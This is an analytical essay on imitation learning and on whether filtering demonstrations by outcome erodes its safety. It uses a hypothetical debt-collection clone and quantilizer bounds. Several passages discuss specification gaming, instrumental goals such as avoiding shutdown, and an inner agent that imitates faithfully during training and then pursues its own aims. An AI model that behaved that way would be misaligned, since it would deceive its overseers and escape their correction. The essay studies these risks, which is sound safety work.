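# Does light filtering by outcome keep the safety of pure imitation?

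## Imitation learning and filtering by outcome

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. For example, a computer logs what a person sees and does while driving a car or answering customers' letters, and a model then learns to produce similar actions in similar situations. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to describe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can do but hardly anyone could write down as a rule.

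Imitation learning is also considered safe. A system trained on results may find ways of getting them that nobody wanted, while a system that copies people should, if the copying goes well, do roughly what people do. But developers often filter the records first, dropping those that ended badly, and train the system to copy the rest. This makes training depend on results, and imitation was appealing partly because it ignored them. It is unclear how much of the safety remains when the filtering is light.

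### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a short procedure. First, someone collects demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a person or another trusted source doing the task. Each record contains a series of situations, the action that followed each one, and how the episode ended. Next, the developer chooses a model, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation s and outputs a probability for each possible action a. This mapping is the policy, written π(a|s). The developer then picks a loss function, a number that grows as the model's predictions depart from what the demonstrator did. Finally, a computer adjusts the model to make the average loss over all the records as small as it can. The resulting policy can act by itself.

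For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is −log π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the demonstrator really took. A small case shows why minimizing it yields a copy. Suppose that in one situation demonstrators chose action A seven times in ten and action B three times in ten. A model that gives A probability p has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), and that expression is smallest at p = 0.7. So the model doesn't learn which action was better, and it doesn't settle on the more common one. It reproduces the proportions, mistakes included. Pure imitation means training of this kind: the model learns to reproduce the distribution of demonstrated behavior, and how well each demonstration turned out plays no part. (Some losses copy less faithfully. Squared error teaches the average action, and if half the drivers passed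 an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is to hit it.)

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is imitation learning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

A clone never copies its demonstrators exactly. Small errors lead it into situations the demonstrators rarely met, where it has little training data and makes more errors. Gammelli and colleagues discuss this problem as covariate shift. One remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, in which the clone acts and the expert then supplies the right action for every situation the clone reached. But the question about filtering would arise even for a clone that copied perfectly.

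In reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward function that scores what happens, the model acts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. In the simplest version, each update pushes up the log-probability of an action in proportion to R, the total reward of its episode. Cloning also pushes up log-probabilities, but it gives every action the same weight, and it uses the demonstrator's actions, while a reinforcement learner typically uses its own. A reinforcement learner can therefore move, over many updates, toward behavior that no person ever showed it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners this way. It maximized its score by traveling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it did not complete the race.

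### Why developers sort the records

Demonstrators make mistakes, and a policy that purely imitates them makes the same mistakes at about the same rate. Introductory accounts tend to assume that the expert acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does for cloning. The formal set-up in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) is closer to practice because its dataset contains both good and erroneous episodes. According to *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the policy will be too. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports that in earlier robotics work, operator skill accounted for a large fraction of the variation in policy performance.

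Dropping the bad records can help a lot. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and sorting objects into containers. Policies trained to imitate all the episodes succeeded at best 46% of the time on the first task and 45% on the second. Policies trained to imitate only the successful episodes reached 94% and 84%. But the demonstrators were software agents at various stages of training, and most of their episodes were failures (the filter kept 244 of 1,500 on the first task and 716 of 3,900 on the second), so the result is weak evidence about lightly filtering the work of competent people.

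Filtering gives less consistent gains when the demonstrators are human. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports experiments on robot tasks, each with demonstrations from several people. On one task, removing some harmful demonstrations improved the policy. On another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On a third, an easy lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance.

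### The outcome filter

An outcome filter keeps or drops each demonstration according to its result, before imitation begins. The filtered clone is the policy trained to imitate the remaining demonstrations.

The simplest filter keeps only the successful records. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for open coding agents, which are programs that repair software on their own. Developers fine-tune them on runs whose final patch passes the tests. When results vary by degree, a developer can rank the records and keep the top share. *Decision Transformer* (2021) calls this percentile behavior cloning and compares the top 10, 25, 40 and 100 percent. It also notes that the only way to find the best percentage is to run the resulting policies. A developer who tunes the cut-off that way therefore selects by result a second time. The filter can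 also use a predicted result. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), a classifier estimates the chance of success at each moment of a demonstration, and the developer keeps the demonstration if the average estimate clears a threshold.

Other developers keep most of the records and weight them by score. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a training set of 5,061 repair runs on 230 software issues, weighted by outcome quality, exploration and number of steps. Gammelli and colleagues describe a finer version that multiplies the loss on each action by the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action in that situation. When the advantage is negative, the formula pushes the model away from the action, whereas a filter only leaves examples out of training.

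*Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a filter as a weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Filtered cloning then has the same algebraic form as the simplest reinforcement-learning update, with a reward of 1 for the kept episodes and 0 for the rest. The remaining difference is that the reinforcement-learning update uses the policy's own episodes, while filtered cloning uses episodes collected by others. Gammelli and colleagues place filtering and weighting under the heading "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", which is a reason to doubt that a filtered clone is simply an imitator.

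### What the score misses, and how hard the filter selects

The proxy score is the measured result that the filter uses. The hidden cost is any harm that the score does not record, and it is negative if the score misses a benefit instead. In Carey's paper, true performance is U + I, where U is the explicit reward that the designer wrote down and I is the implicit remainder. The proxy score is U, and the hidden cost is −I.

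Coding agents show the gap in a harmless form. A run that passes the tests may still include repetitive file inspection or erratic tool use, and Li and colleagues note that the model imitates these too. They took 155,144 successful runs, which had all received the same score, and ranked them by the structure of the process. Models trained on the top-ranked runs did better on a standard test of software repair than models trained on random or bottom-ranked ones.

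The retained share, q, is the fraction of demonstrations that the filter keeps. A light filter has q near 1, or at least not far below one half. How hard a filter selects is usually measured in bits, log₂(1/q), so keeping half the demonstrations is one bit of selection and keeping a quarter is two. The post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews a similar measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which defines the optimization behind an outcome, in bits, as the negative log₂ of the probability of doing at least that well by default.

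Bits describe the filter as a whole. For a particular behavior, the useful number is the density ratio, or how many times more likely the behavior is after filtering than among the original demonstrators. It equals the fraction of records with that behavior that pass, divided by q. If a filter keeps half of all records and three quarters of those that contain some behavior, the ratio is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. The highest possible ratio is 1/q, which occurs when every record with the behavior passes.

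| Retained share q | Bits of selection | Density ratio of a kept record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 |

By this scale, Omori and colleagues used heavy filters. The filters came to about 2.5 bits on the robot-arm tasks and 3.3 bits on a set of simulated walking and hopping tasks, where the rule kept the top 10%.

KL divergence measures how far a new probability distribution is from an old one by averaging the logarithm of their density ratio, new over old, over draws from the new distribution. If a filter keeps a fraction q of the records and drops the rest, every kept record has the same ratio, 1/q, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/q), which equals the bits of selection. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* includes the same identity and uses KL divergence to measure how much a proxy has been optimized. Weighted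 training has no single q, but its KL divergence can be used instead as long as no weight is negative.

The OpenAI post also reports that with reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, the company could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats, or about 14 bits, before the true objective started to fall. To reach the same divergence, a filter would have to keep only one record in roughly 22,000. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI found that different methods gain different amounts from the same KL divergence, and the number of bits doesn't show what the proxy left out.

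### The clerks

A hypothetical company whose clerks collect overdue accounts wants a model that can do their job. It has logs of 10,000 closed accounts, each recording every letter and call and the sum recovered. Some clerks wrote late, and some forgot to offer payment by instalments. A few threatened debtors illegally, for example with arrest, on 100 of the accounts. The logs include the wording of those threats, but the company scores an account only by the money recovered, so the score leaves out the fear and loss the threats caused. It also leaves out some benefits, as when a clerk sent a debtor to a free advice service and the company recovered no more than it would have anyway.

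The company ranks the 10,000 accounts by money recovered, keeps the top half and trains a clone on those 5,000. This is a light filter, with q = 0.5 and one bit of selection. Whether the filtered clone is about as safe as a clone of all 10,000 accounts depends on what made pure imitation safe to begin with, and there are two explanations for that.

On the first account, imitation is safe because the model has no objective. Krueger (2019), in *imitation learning considered unsafe*, reports the intuition that supervised learning is quite safe because it lacks "any built-in incentive to influence the world". He grants that intuition some validity but warns that it may create false confidence. If imitation is safe for this reason, even a light filter is a concern, because the choice of training records then depends on their outcomes. Keeping more of the records weakens that dependence but doesn't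 remove it.

On the second account, imitation is safe because the model stays close to what people do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a learner that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. Their argument is about learners that imitate humans, and extending it to filtered records is a further step. But if closeness is the source of the safety, the clone's safety depends on how far the filter moves it from the original clerks, and a one-bit filter moves it only a little.

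## The view that imitation is safe because it has no objective

If imitation is safe because the model has no objective, the company should train its clone on all 10,000 accounts, and dropping even a handful for poor recovery is a mistake. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A trained system becomes dangerous when results feed back into which behavior it produces.
2. In pure imitation, results have no route by which to do that.
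3. An outcome filter gives them one.
4. So any outcome filter, however light, gives up the safety of pure imitation.

The claim about danger comes from cases like the Coastrunners boat, which learned to circle without anyone intending or even thinking of it. The fear is that training a more capable system on a larger task would favor behavior such as gathering money or avoiding shutdown, since these help raise almost any score. Alignment researchers call such aims instrumental goals.

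Pure imitation does seem to lack the route, because its loss doesn't depend on anything that happened after the clerk acted. The company could check this by shuffling the column of sums recovered, so that every account has another account's sum, and then training again. A pure clone would be the same as before, apart from the usual randomness of training, because training never uses that column. Shuffling would change a filtered clone, because the filter would select a different 5,000 accounts.

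The part about pure imitation is close to an intuition Krueger reported about supervised learning, that the learner acquires no instrumental goals because it only gets better at the input in front of it. Krueger wasn't writing about filtered records, and he might not accept the steps that extend his remark to filters. He did warn that a supervised learner could end up acting as if it wanted to influence the world, and he listed outer-loop optimization among the things this might depend on. Outer-loop optimization means adjusting the training procedure according to how the trained models perform, as a developer does when tuning a filter's cut-off by running the resulting policies.

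Some researchers make a related argument about goal-directed agents. They think a system can act in the world by itself without being goal-directed, and their example is a system that imitates another agent. Skeptics answer that if the demonstrator has goals, a copy that works in new situations has to reason toward goals in much the same way. A weaker claim survives this objection. An imitator is about as goal-directed as the people it copies, or somewhat less, and many of the feared failures need more goal-directedness than that. This claim allows the imitator some goals, so it doesn't support the conclusion that any amount of filtering is too much.

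The four steps also treat two kinds of feedback as the same. The boat was trained on its own results over many rounds, and it needed that repeated feedback to find something nobody had shown it. The company's filter uses the clerks' results once, to pick the 5,000 accounts used to train the clone. After that training, nothing the clone does will change it. The filter only removes records, so it can't add a trick that no clerk tried.

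### Selection and control

Whether one pass through the records counts as optimization depends partly on what the word means. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) proposed splitting the idea of an optimizer in two. He was responding to an essay on mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that run their own search toward some goal. The essay counted only systems that search internally as optimizers, so a bottle cap isn't one, although it keeps water in well. Demski agreed with leaving out bottle caps, but he thought the definition also left out things that deserve attention, such as plants, which do complicated things in complicated surroundings without any obvious search.

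Selection, in his sense, means choosing among options that one can try and score. His example is simulated annealing, a search procedure that repeatedly builds a candidate (say, a set of weights for a neural network) and gets a score for it. Scoring one candidate doesn't change how good the next one is, and only the final choice matters. Control means steering a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight, and each correction it makes changes which corrections are still possible.

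This difference matters for Yudkowsky's measure, which compares a result with a set of possibilities. In selection, all the possibilities exist, so an observer can compare the winner with a random pick. For the missile, the observer has to imagine what an unguided missile would have done, and reasonable people may choose different baselines. Bits are therefore a much better measure for a filter than for the policy it produces.

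Demski calls a filter the most basic example of selection. He thinks its power is limited because it selects only once. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats.

The company could get the same effect by repeating its light filter. Suppose the clone handles the next 10,000 accounts, the company trains a new clone on the half that recovered the most money, and it repeats this with each new clone. In a bad case, threats always put an account in the top half and each clone copies its training records exactly. If threats start in 1% of accounts, they appear in 2% of the kept accounts after the first filter, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and in all of them after the seventh. Each round is a one-bit filter, but the seven together select as hard as a single filter that keeps the best 78 accounts in 10,000. Here the clones' own results feed back into training, so the no-objective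 argument applies much more strongly than it does to one pass.

The company's single filter is selection by Demski's criteria, because the company can score every account, reading one account doesn't alter another, and sorting the files doesn't affect any debtor. The resulting clone is a controller. After it writes to a debtor, the debtor pays, complains or moves house, so the situation has changed by the time it sends the next letter. Demski points out that people very often make controllers by search, as when they train a neural network to control a robot in a physics simulation.

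But that is also true of the clone trained on all 10,000 accounts. Its training searches through possible network weights for a set that predicts the clerks' letters well, and Demski counts neural network training as a selection process. The pure clone also steers debtors toward payment when it writes to them, as the clerks did. So pure imitation does involve selection and does produce something that steers, but it doesn't select by the money recovered.

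Demski's examples also show how much controllers vary. A thermostat corrects the temperature when its sensor shows that it is off. A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is, probably with fixed formulas and no search. A chess program plays one game in which every move counts, but it picks each move by searching through many, so it is a controller with selection inside. A clerk clone could work like the thermostat, with a learned response to each kind of reply, or like the chess program, comparing several possible letters before it sends one. Neither filtering the records nor leaving them alone determines which kind the company gets.

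Demski isn't confident that the line between selection and control is sharp. He considers defining selection as offline optimization, where only the end result matters, and control as online optimization, where every outcome along the way counts. Evolution doesn't fit this definition, because it is clearly selection but looks more like an online process. He also considers a gambler choosing among slot machines. Playing a machine doesn't change its odds, which resembles selection, but Demski still calls this control because each pull costs or pays real money. By the end he suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, and that some systems, such as a chess program, need both.

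One reader who had studied control systems commented that a robot built with one mental strategy can emulate a robot built with another, so the distinction between strategies helps widen one's expectations about a system but does little to narrow them. That seems right for clones, because someone can know that a developer selected the records without knowing how the finished policy chooses its letters.

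Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by what a system does, regardless of how it does it. Roughly, a system optimizes if it tends to end up in a small set of states from a much wider range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. If a clone reliably gets debtors to pay, the clone and its debtors together come close to meeting that definition, whether or not anyone filtered the records. This alone doesn't seem to make pure imitation dangerous, since the human clerks meet the definition too.

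### How much selection matters

The amount of selection matters, though a defender of the no-objective view might object that even a weak filter optimizes for results, which was the thing to avoid. Suppose the company drops only the 10 accounts with the worst recovery. The retained share is 0.999, the filter applies about 0.0014 bits of selection, and no behavior can become more than about 1.001 times as common as it was. If the company instead keeps only the 10 best accounts and drops the other 9,990, the filter applies about 10 bits. The four steps give the same verdict on both filters, even though the difference would matter to anyone who had to approve one of them.

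Defending the verdict on the 10 dropped accounts requires a reason why a tiny dependence on results does more than tiny harm. One possible reason is that any influence of results on training makes the network a different kind of thing. This is hard to believe when only 10 accounts are missing, because the network trains on the remaining 9,990 and has no access to the reason the others are gone. If a disk failure had wiped out the same 10, the clone would have been identical.

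A better reason concerns the people who run the training. A company that drops 10 accounts one year may drop 1,000 the next and start repeating the filter the year after. An auditor can check the rule "never let training depend on the sums recovered" by looking at which columns the software reads, but "filter only lightly" would lead to an argument about every new model. I find nothing wrong with this as a case for a strict rule.

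 It doesn't show, though, that the clone trained on 9,990 accounts is any more dangerous than the clone trained on all of them.

Ordinary copying errors probably move a real clone further from the clerks than a filter of 0.0014 bits does. But the filter tends to raise the sum recovered, while copying errors have no particular tendency to do so, and a bit count doesn't measure this difference in direction. It also measures only the selection of records, so when luck affects outcomes, a policy trained on lightly selected records can steer events in ways the count doesn't capture.

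### Three filters of the same size

The direction of a filter's selection is easier to see when the amount of selection is fixed. Suppose the company makes three training sets from its logs, each with 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts. It picks the first set at random, fills the second with the accounts whose letters contain the fewest spelling mistakes, and fills the third with the accounts that recovered the most money. Each filter keeps half the accounts, so each applies one bit of selection.

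The coin filter leaves the mix of clerk behavior about the same. Of the 100 accounts with illegal threats, 50 pass, give or take five or ten, so threats stay at about 1% of the records. The clone has less data and will be a little less accurate, but the filter doesn't favor any kind of behavior.

The effect of the spelling filter depends on how well the threats were spelled. If the clerks who made threats wrote in a hurry, the filter would remove most of the threats. If they copied the threats from a neatly typed template, 80 of the 100 might pass. The money filter could easily pass 80 as well, if threats tend to work. These invented numbers give the following comparison.

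| Filter | Threat accounts kept, of 100 | Share of kept accounts | Density ratio of threats | Does the clone change if someone shuffles the sums recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | about 50 | 1% | about 1 | No |
| Spelling | 80 | 1.6% | 1.6 | No |
| Money recovered | 80 | 1.6% | 1.6 | Yes |

On the no-objective view, only the money filter makes imitation less safe, because only that filter lets results into training. But the spelling clone is just as likely as the money clone to send a debtor a threat. To predict how a particular clone will treat people, it doesn't matter how the threats became more common.

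Which filter raised the rate of threats does matter for guessing what else became more common. The spelling filter raised it by coincidence, because of the template. The money filter raised it because threats bring in money, and it will do the same for anything else that brings in money, including methods the company has never noticed. The company could look for threats in the kept accounts and remove them, but it would have a harder time listing every other harmful way to get paid. Someone who knows that the company filtered by money can predict the direction of the errors without reading any letters, and can predict that they will get worse with every extra bit of filtering.

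The no-objective view is right to single out filters that use results, a distinction that counting bits would miss. But it wrongly treats the distinction as all or nothing. A one-bit money filter pushes toward whatever makes money, but only by a limited amount.

A filter can also favor good conduct. The company could drop the 100 accounts with threats, regardless of the money, which is a filter with q = 0.99. Most people would expect a clone trained on the rest to be safer than the pure one. This is consistent with the four steps, which concern only results, but it is a reminder that a training set can improve when somebody selects it with an aim.

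### Clerks already choose by results

The hardest objection to this view is that pure imitation was never free of objectives, because the people who supplied the demonstrations had objectives of their own. A clerk who finds that a friendly phone call works better than a third letter makes more phone calls, and managers teach new clerks the methods that worked for earlier ones. The clerks' behavior therefore depends on results before the company records a single account.

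The company may also have filtered the clerks themselves. Suppose that in each of the last three years it dismissed the quarter of its clerks who recovered the least money. About 42% of the clerks who started three years ago would remain, which is roughly 1.2 bits of selection by money recovered. That is more than the one-bit filter the company now proposes for the logs, and it doesn't include what the surviving clerks learned on the job. A clone trained on all 10,000 accounts would count as pure imitation, but it would copy people the company had already selected by the same score.

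Much of the text that language models learn from has a similar history. Programmers usually share code after they get it to run. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked than one that failed, and few people publish the business letters that lost them a customer. Demski gives selection bias in statistics as an example of a filter, and published writing has plenty of it. A developer who trains on a collection of such writing without checking any outcomes is still using text that other people filtered by outcome.

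The shuffling test from earlier doesn't detect any of this. If the company scrambles the sums recovered today, the pure clone stays the same, even though the sums had already shaped the letters it imitates. The claim that results can't affect behavior under pure imitation therefore holds only for the company's training software, not for the whole process that produced the clone.

One response is to accept that pure imitation wasn't safe either. This is consistent, but then light filtering has no safety to remove, and the argument against it fails. Another response is that some dependence on results is tolerable if it comes from the demonstrators, but anyone who says this needs to explain why the source of the dependence matters.

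### Copied aims and added aims

The usual explanation is that an aim copied from people differs from one added by the trainer. There are several reasons to think so, and not all of them count against light filtering.

People's aims come with restraints. A clerk wants to recover money, but she also worries about the law, dislikes shouting, and feels sorry for some of the debtors, and her letters reflect all of this. The company's score measures only the money, so a filter built on it can remove the restraint and keep the rest. Suppose that in 300 of the 10,000 accounts a clerk let a sick debtor off part of the debt. Few of these accounts will rank in the top half. If 30 do, this leniency falls from 3% of the records to 0.6%, a fivefold drop from a one-bit filter. A filter that keeps half the records can at most double how common a behavior is, but it can remove one altogether. This seems to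 me the best argument that the trainer's aim is worse than the clerks' own.

 

It is weaker where the demonstrators were already working for the same score. If the company paid its clerks a commission, many of them would have stopped being lenient before the model was trained, and the filter would have less leniency to remove.

Another reason is scale. A clerk who became much more capable would get better at recovering money, but a much more capable imitator of her would only get better at predicting what she, with her ordinary abilities, would write. A more capable reinforcement learner gets better at whatever its reward measures. The filtered clone falls on the imitation side of this difference, because its training target is the set of letters in 5,000 finished accounts. A more capable network would match those letters more exactly without surpassing them. The target changes only if the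 company filters the clone's own work and trains again.

People also don't usually push any aim to extremes. A clerk thinks of a few things to try, mostly ones her colleagues would recognize as normal, and picks one. A system that searches a huge number of possible letters for the one with the highest predicted recovery may find one for which the prediction is unreliable. A filter doesn't search this way, because it chooses among letters that clerks actually sent. On both points, the difference between copied and added aims is a reason to worry about reinforcement learning and repeated filtering, but much less of a reason to worry about one light pass.

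Some defenders of imitation add that an imitator gets its goals from the person it imitates, so if she changes her mind, the imitator follows. This holds only if the system keeps learning from her. If the law changes and the clerks stop calling on Sundays, a clone trained on last year's logs will keep calling on Sundays until the company retrains it. Defenders also suggest that an imitator unsure what a person would do in a new situation could hold back and find out. An imitator could be built that way, but ordinary behavioral cloning doesn't include this. In a situation unlike anything in its records, a cloned policy still produces some action, and nobody can be sure that a clerk would have done the same. Filtering makes this somewhat worse by leaving fewer records, but so would removing the same number of records at random.

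### Whether the imitation or the optimization comes first

In online discussions, alignment researchers have debated a deeper version of this question. They distinguish two ways a network that imitates people could come to pursue goals. In the first, the network plans because it has learned to copy people, who plan, so the imitation is upstream of the optimization. In the second, the network contains something with an aim of its own, which imitates people because doing so served that aim during training. The optimization is then upstream of the imitation.

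A clone of the first sort might plan a series of letters because clerks plan them. A clone of the second sort might send exactly the same letters until they stopped serving its aim, and then do something no clerk would do. A clone's aim is copied from people, in the sense that defenders of imitation want, only if the clone has that aim because it imitates people.

Those who think imitation was primary in the language models of the time pointed to how people got useful planning out of them. Having a model imitate a person solving a problem was much easier than setting up a case where the model had to solve a hard problem to predict what a person would write. This was a sensible observation about models that had learned mostly by prediction, but it is a weaker guide to today's leading models, which developers also train with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

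The opposing argument is that if training favors simple solutions, it might eventually favor an agent over a direct simulation of a human brain. The brain is complicated, so a network that learned to simulate one would need a complicated description. A fairly simple agent that understood the world well could predict people by working out a lot about them from their circumstances, including their evolutionary history. Proponents of this argument expect training to start favoring the agent before AI systems can do tasks that need reasoning of that quality, but they haven't been able to name a concrete milestone.

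Critics of the simplicity argument reply that such an agent would be simple to describe but slow to run. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is an example of a simple method that uses enormous amounts of computation. A trained network has to produce its answer quickly, which may leave no room for a simple but slow method. Defenders of the argument answer that ordinary training limits running time but doesn't reward a network for finishing sooner, while common techniques that keep the weights small do reward something like simplicity. Other participants doubt that the distinction is worth drawing, since a network that imitates an optimizer is an optimizer. Even those who find it useful expect most real networks to be a mixture, and one participant thought nobody could settle the matter without experiments.

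An outcome filter contributes little to this problem. To copy the kept accounts well, a network has to capture in some form which letters tend to end in payment, and a goal-seeking system could use that knowledge. But the network already needed much of the same knowledge to copy the full logs, because the clerks chose their letters partly by what they expected to work. If imitation comes first, the lightly filtered clone copies the aims of a slightly more successful group of clerks. If optimization comes first, the problem is an aim that arose inside the network. Krueger raised that possibility about imitation learning without any filter, and the company could have run into it with all 10,000 accounts.

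## The view that imitation is safe because it stays close to human behavior

The other explanation for the safety of imitation concerns only what the model does. Clerks have written to debtors for a very long time without causing a catastrophe, so a model that does roughly what clerks do shouldn't cause one either, whether or not something inside the network deserves to be called a goal. On this view, the risk of filtering depends on how far it moves the model from the clerks' behavior, which the density ratio measures.

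### Why a good copy would not seize control

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever controlled humanity. They add that training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a human, a target they consider safe in itself. They therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a disaster from imitation and ask for rigor at every step of the prediction.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the same attraction in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay about a system he called a copycat, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage, he wrote, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". In an online discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one researcher thought imitation safer for a similar reason. An imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, while a system trained on human approval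 may find very creative ways to earn it, some of them harmful. This doesn't rule out mistakes. A clone can still send a letter that no clerk would send, but pure imitation doesn't reward the mistake when it happens to work.

Copying humans also limits what a model can do. Cohen and Hutter consider a language model prompted to continue a story in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world. The model predicts what a human author would write next, and human authors can describe a takeover in fiction but don't know how to carry one out.

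Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a part of the network that takes over the rest. In one version, an agent inside the network imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it alone, and then acts on its own aims afterward. They reply that such an agent would contribute nothing during training, because some other part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and the agent only approves the answer every time. Training should then repurpose the part of the network that the agent occupies. They also doubt that the agent would come to believe its outputs affect the outside world, because it never observes this in training. They don't claim that this settles the matter. But the reply applies equally to a filtered clone and a pure one, because it relies only on a loss function that rewards accurate copying, and removing half the accounts doesn't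 change that function.

Their main premise is harder to carry over, because a filtered clone can be distinguished from the clerks. Suppose a judge sees one closed account and has to guess whether it came from the clerks or from a perfect clone of the top half. Only the clerks produce accounts in the bottom half. If she guesses "clerks" for those and "clone" for the rest, she will be right three times out of four, and after ten accounts she will hardly ever be wrong. With q = 0.9, she would be right only 55% of the time on a single account.

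But the judge has learned only that one collector gets paid more often than the other. Clerks did handle accounts in all the ways the clone does, and a more successful collector is still a recognizable human type. The filtered clone stays close to human behavior in a weaker sense: it does only what clerks do, but does some of it more often. Its safety then depends on how large that increase is.

Real clones don't reliably stay close to human behavior, which is why Christiano thought the copycat was seriously flawed. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of closeness, including KL divergence and the difficulty of telling the two apart, the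 robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Failure is then 20 times as common as in the demonstrations. A filter could cause that large an increase only by keeping 5% of the records or fewer, so a clone of unfiltered records can end up further from its demonstrators than a clone of lightly filtered ones.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing guarantee into the system. In one proposal, the system keeps several likely models of the demonstrator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time.

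### Imitating the top share is quantilization

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers, which are optimizers limited by the rates at which people do things. She was concerned about agents that maximize an incomplete score, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, for example the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q. With q = 1 it is a plain imitator, and as q approaches zero it comes to always take the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

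MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this because hardly any human would. Quantilizers also avoid an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result, which is that such an agent might build a maximizer because a maximizer would easily achieve that result. A quantilizer can build one too, but at most 1/q times as often as the people whose behavior it samples would.

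Carey explicitly connects quantilizers with filtering. His agent ranks the demonstrations by proxy score and imitates only the top share. The company does the same with its accounts, so a perfect clone of the top half would be a quantilizer with q = 0.5, and the clerks' behavior would be its trusted distribution.

The company's clone will fall short of that ideal. The company has a sample of accounts and doesn't know the clerks' exact habits, and the network copies the sample only approximately. Carey mentions both errors as possible threats to his guarantees. When a task has many steps, he also treats a whole way of carrying it out as one action. Taylor's ranking uses each action's expected result, whereas the company ranks accounts by their actual results, which depend partly on luck, and this causes separate problems.

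### How much a filter can multiply a hidden cost

Let D(a) be the share of all accounts that the clerks handled in manner a, and let Q(a) be the share among the accounts that pass the filter. The density ratio can't exceed 1/q, so:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose handling an account in manner a has a hidden cost h(a) that is never negative. The clerks' average hidden cost is k, the sum of D(a)·h(a) over every manner a. The filtered clone's average is the sum of Q(a)·h(a), which is at most k/q because no Q(a) exceeds D(a)/q. Keeping half the records (q = 0.5) can therefore at most double the average hidden cost. MIRI gives the same bound for heavier selection, at most 10 times the cost at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01.

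The derivation doesn't use any description of the harm. The company could rely on it without knowing that its clerks ever threatened anybody, as long as it had reason to believe their average hidden cost was low.

A branch office with 1,000 closed accounts illustrates the bound. Two involve a threat, and each threat does 500 dollars of harm that the score leaves out, so k is 1 dollar per account. Threats are very effective, so both accounts rank in the top ten. The table also includes invented figures for the average sum recovered.

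| Retained share q | Accounts kept | Share with a threat | Average hidden cost | Average recovered | Recovered minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% | $1 | $100 | $99 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.4% | $2 | $130 | $128 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2% | $10 | $170 | $160 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20% | $100 | $200 | $100 |

In every row the hidden cost equals k/q, because both threats always pass the filter. If threats worked no better than ordinary letters, about one of the two would pass a filter that keeps half, and the clone would make threats at roughly the clerks' rate. If threats made debtors less willing to pay, the filter would probably remove both.

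The bound doesn't determine which q the company should choose. With these figures, the best balance of money and hidden cost is at q = 0.1, which is not a light filter. If each threat did 5,000 dollars of harm, k would be 10 dollars and the totals would be 90, 110, 70 and −800 dollars, so keeping half would be best. If k were 40 dollars, keeping every account would be best. The right choice depends on how steeply the score rises as the filter tightens and on how much hidden harm the clerks already do, which the company hasn't measured.

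### Why no other method has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the best worst-case guarantee, and Carey restates the proof. Suppose the company knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k among the clerks. Let r be the largest factor by which a method of choosing how to handle accounts raises the rate of any behavior. In the worst case, all of the clerks' hidden cost comes from the behavior whose rate rises by r, and the method's average hidden cost is r times k. The guarantee on hidden cost therefore depends only on r, the largest density ratio.

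Among all methods whose largest ratio is 1/q or less, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring behaviors as far as the limit allows and drops the others. So for any other method, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

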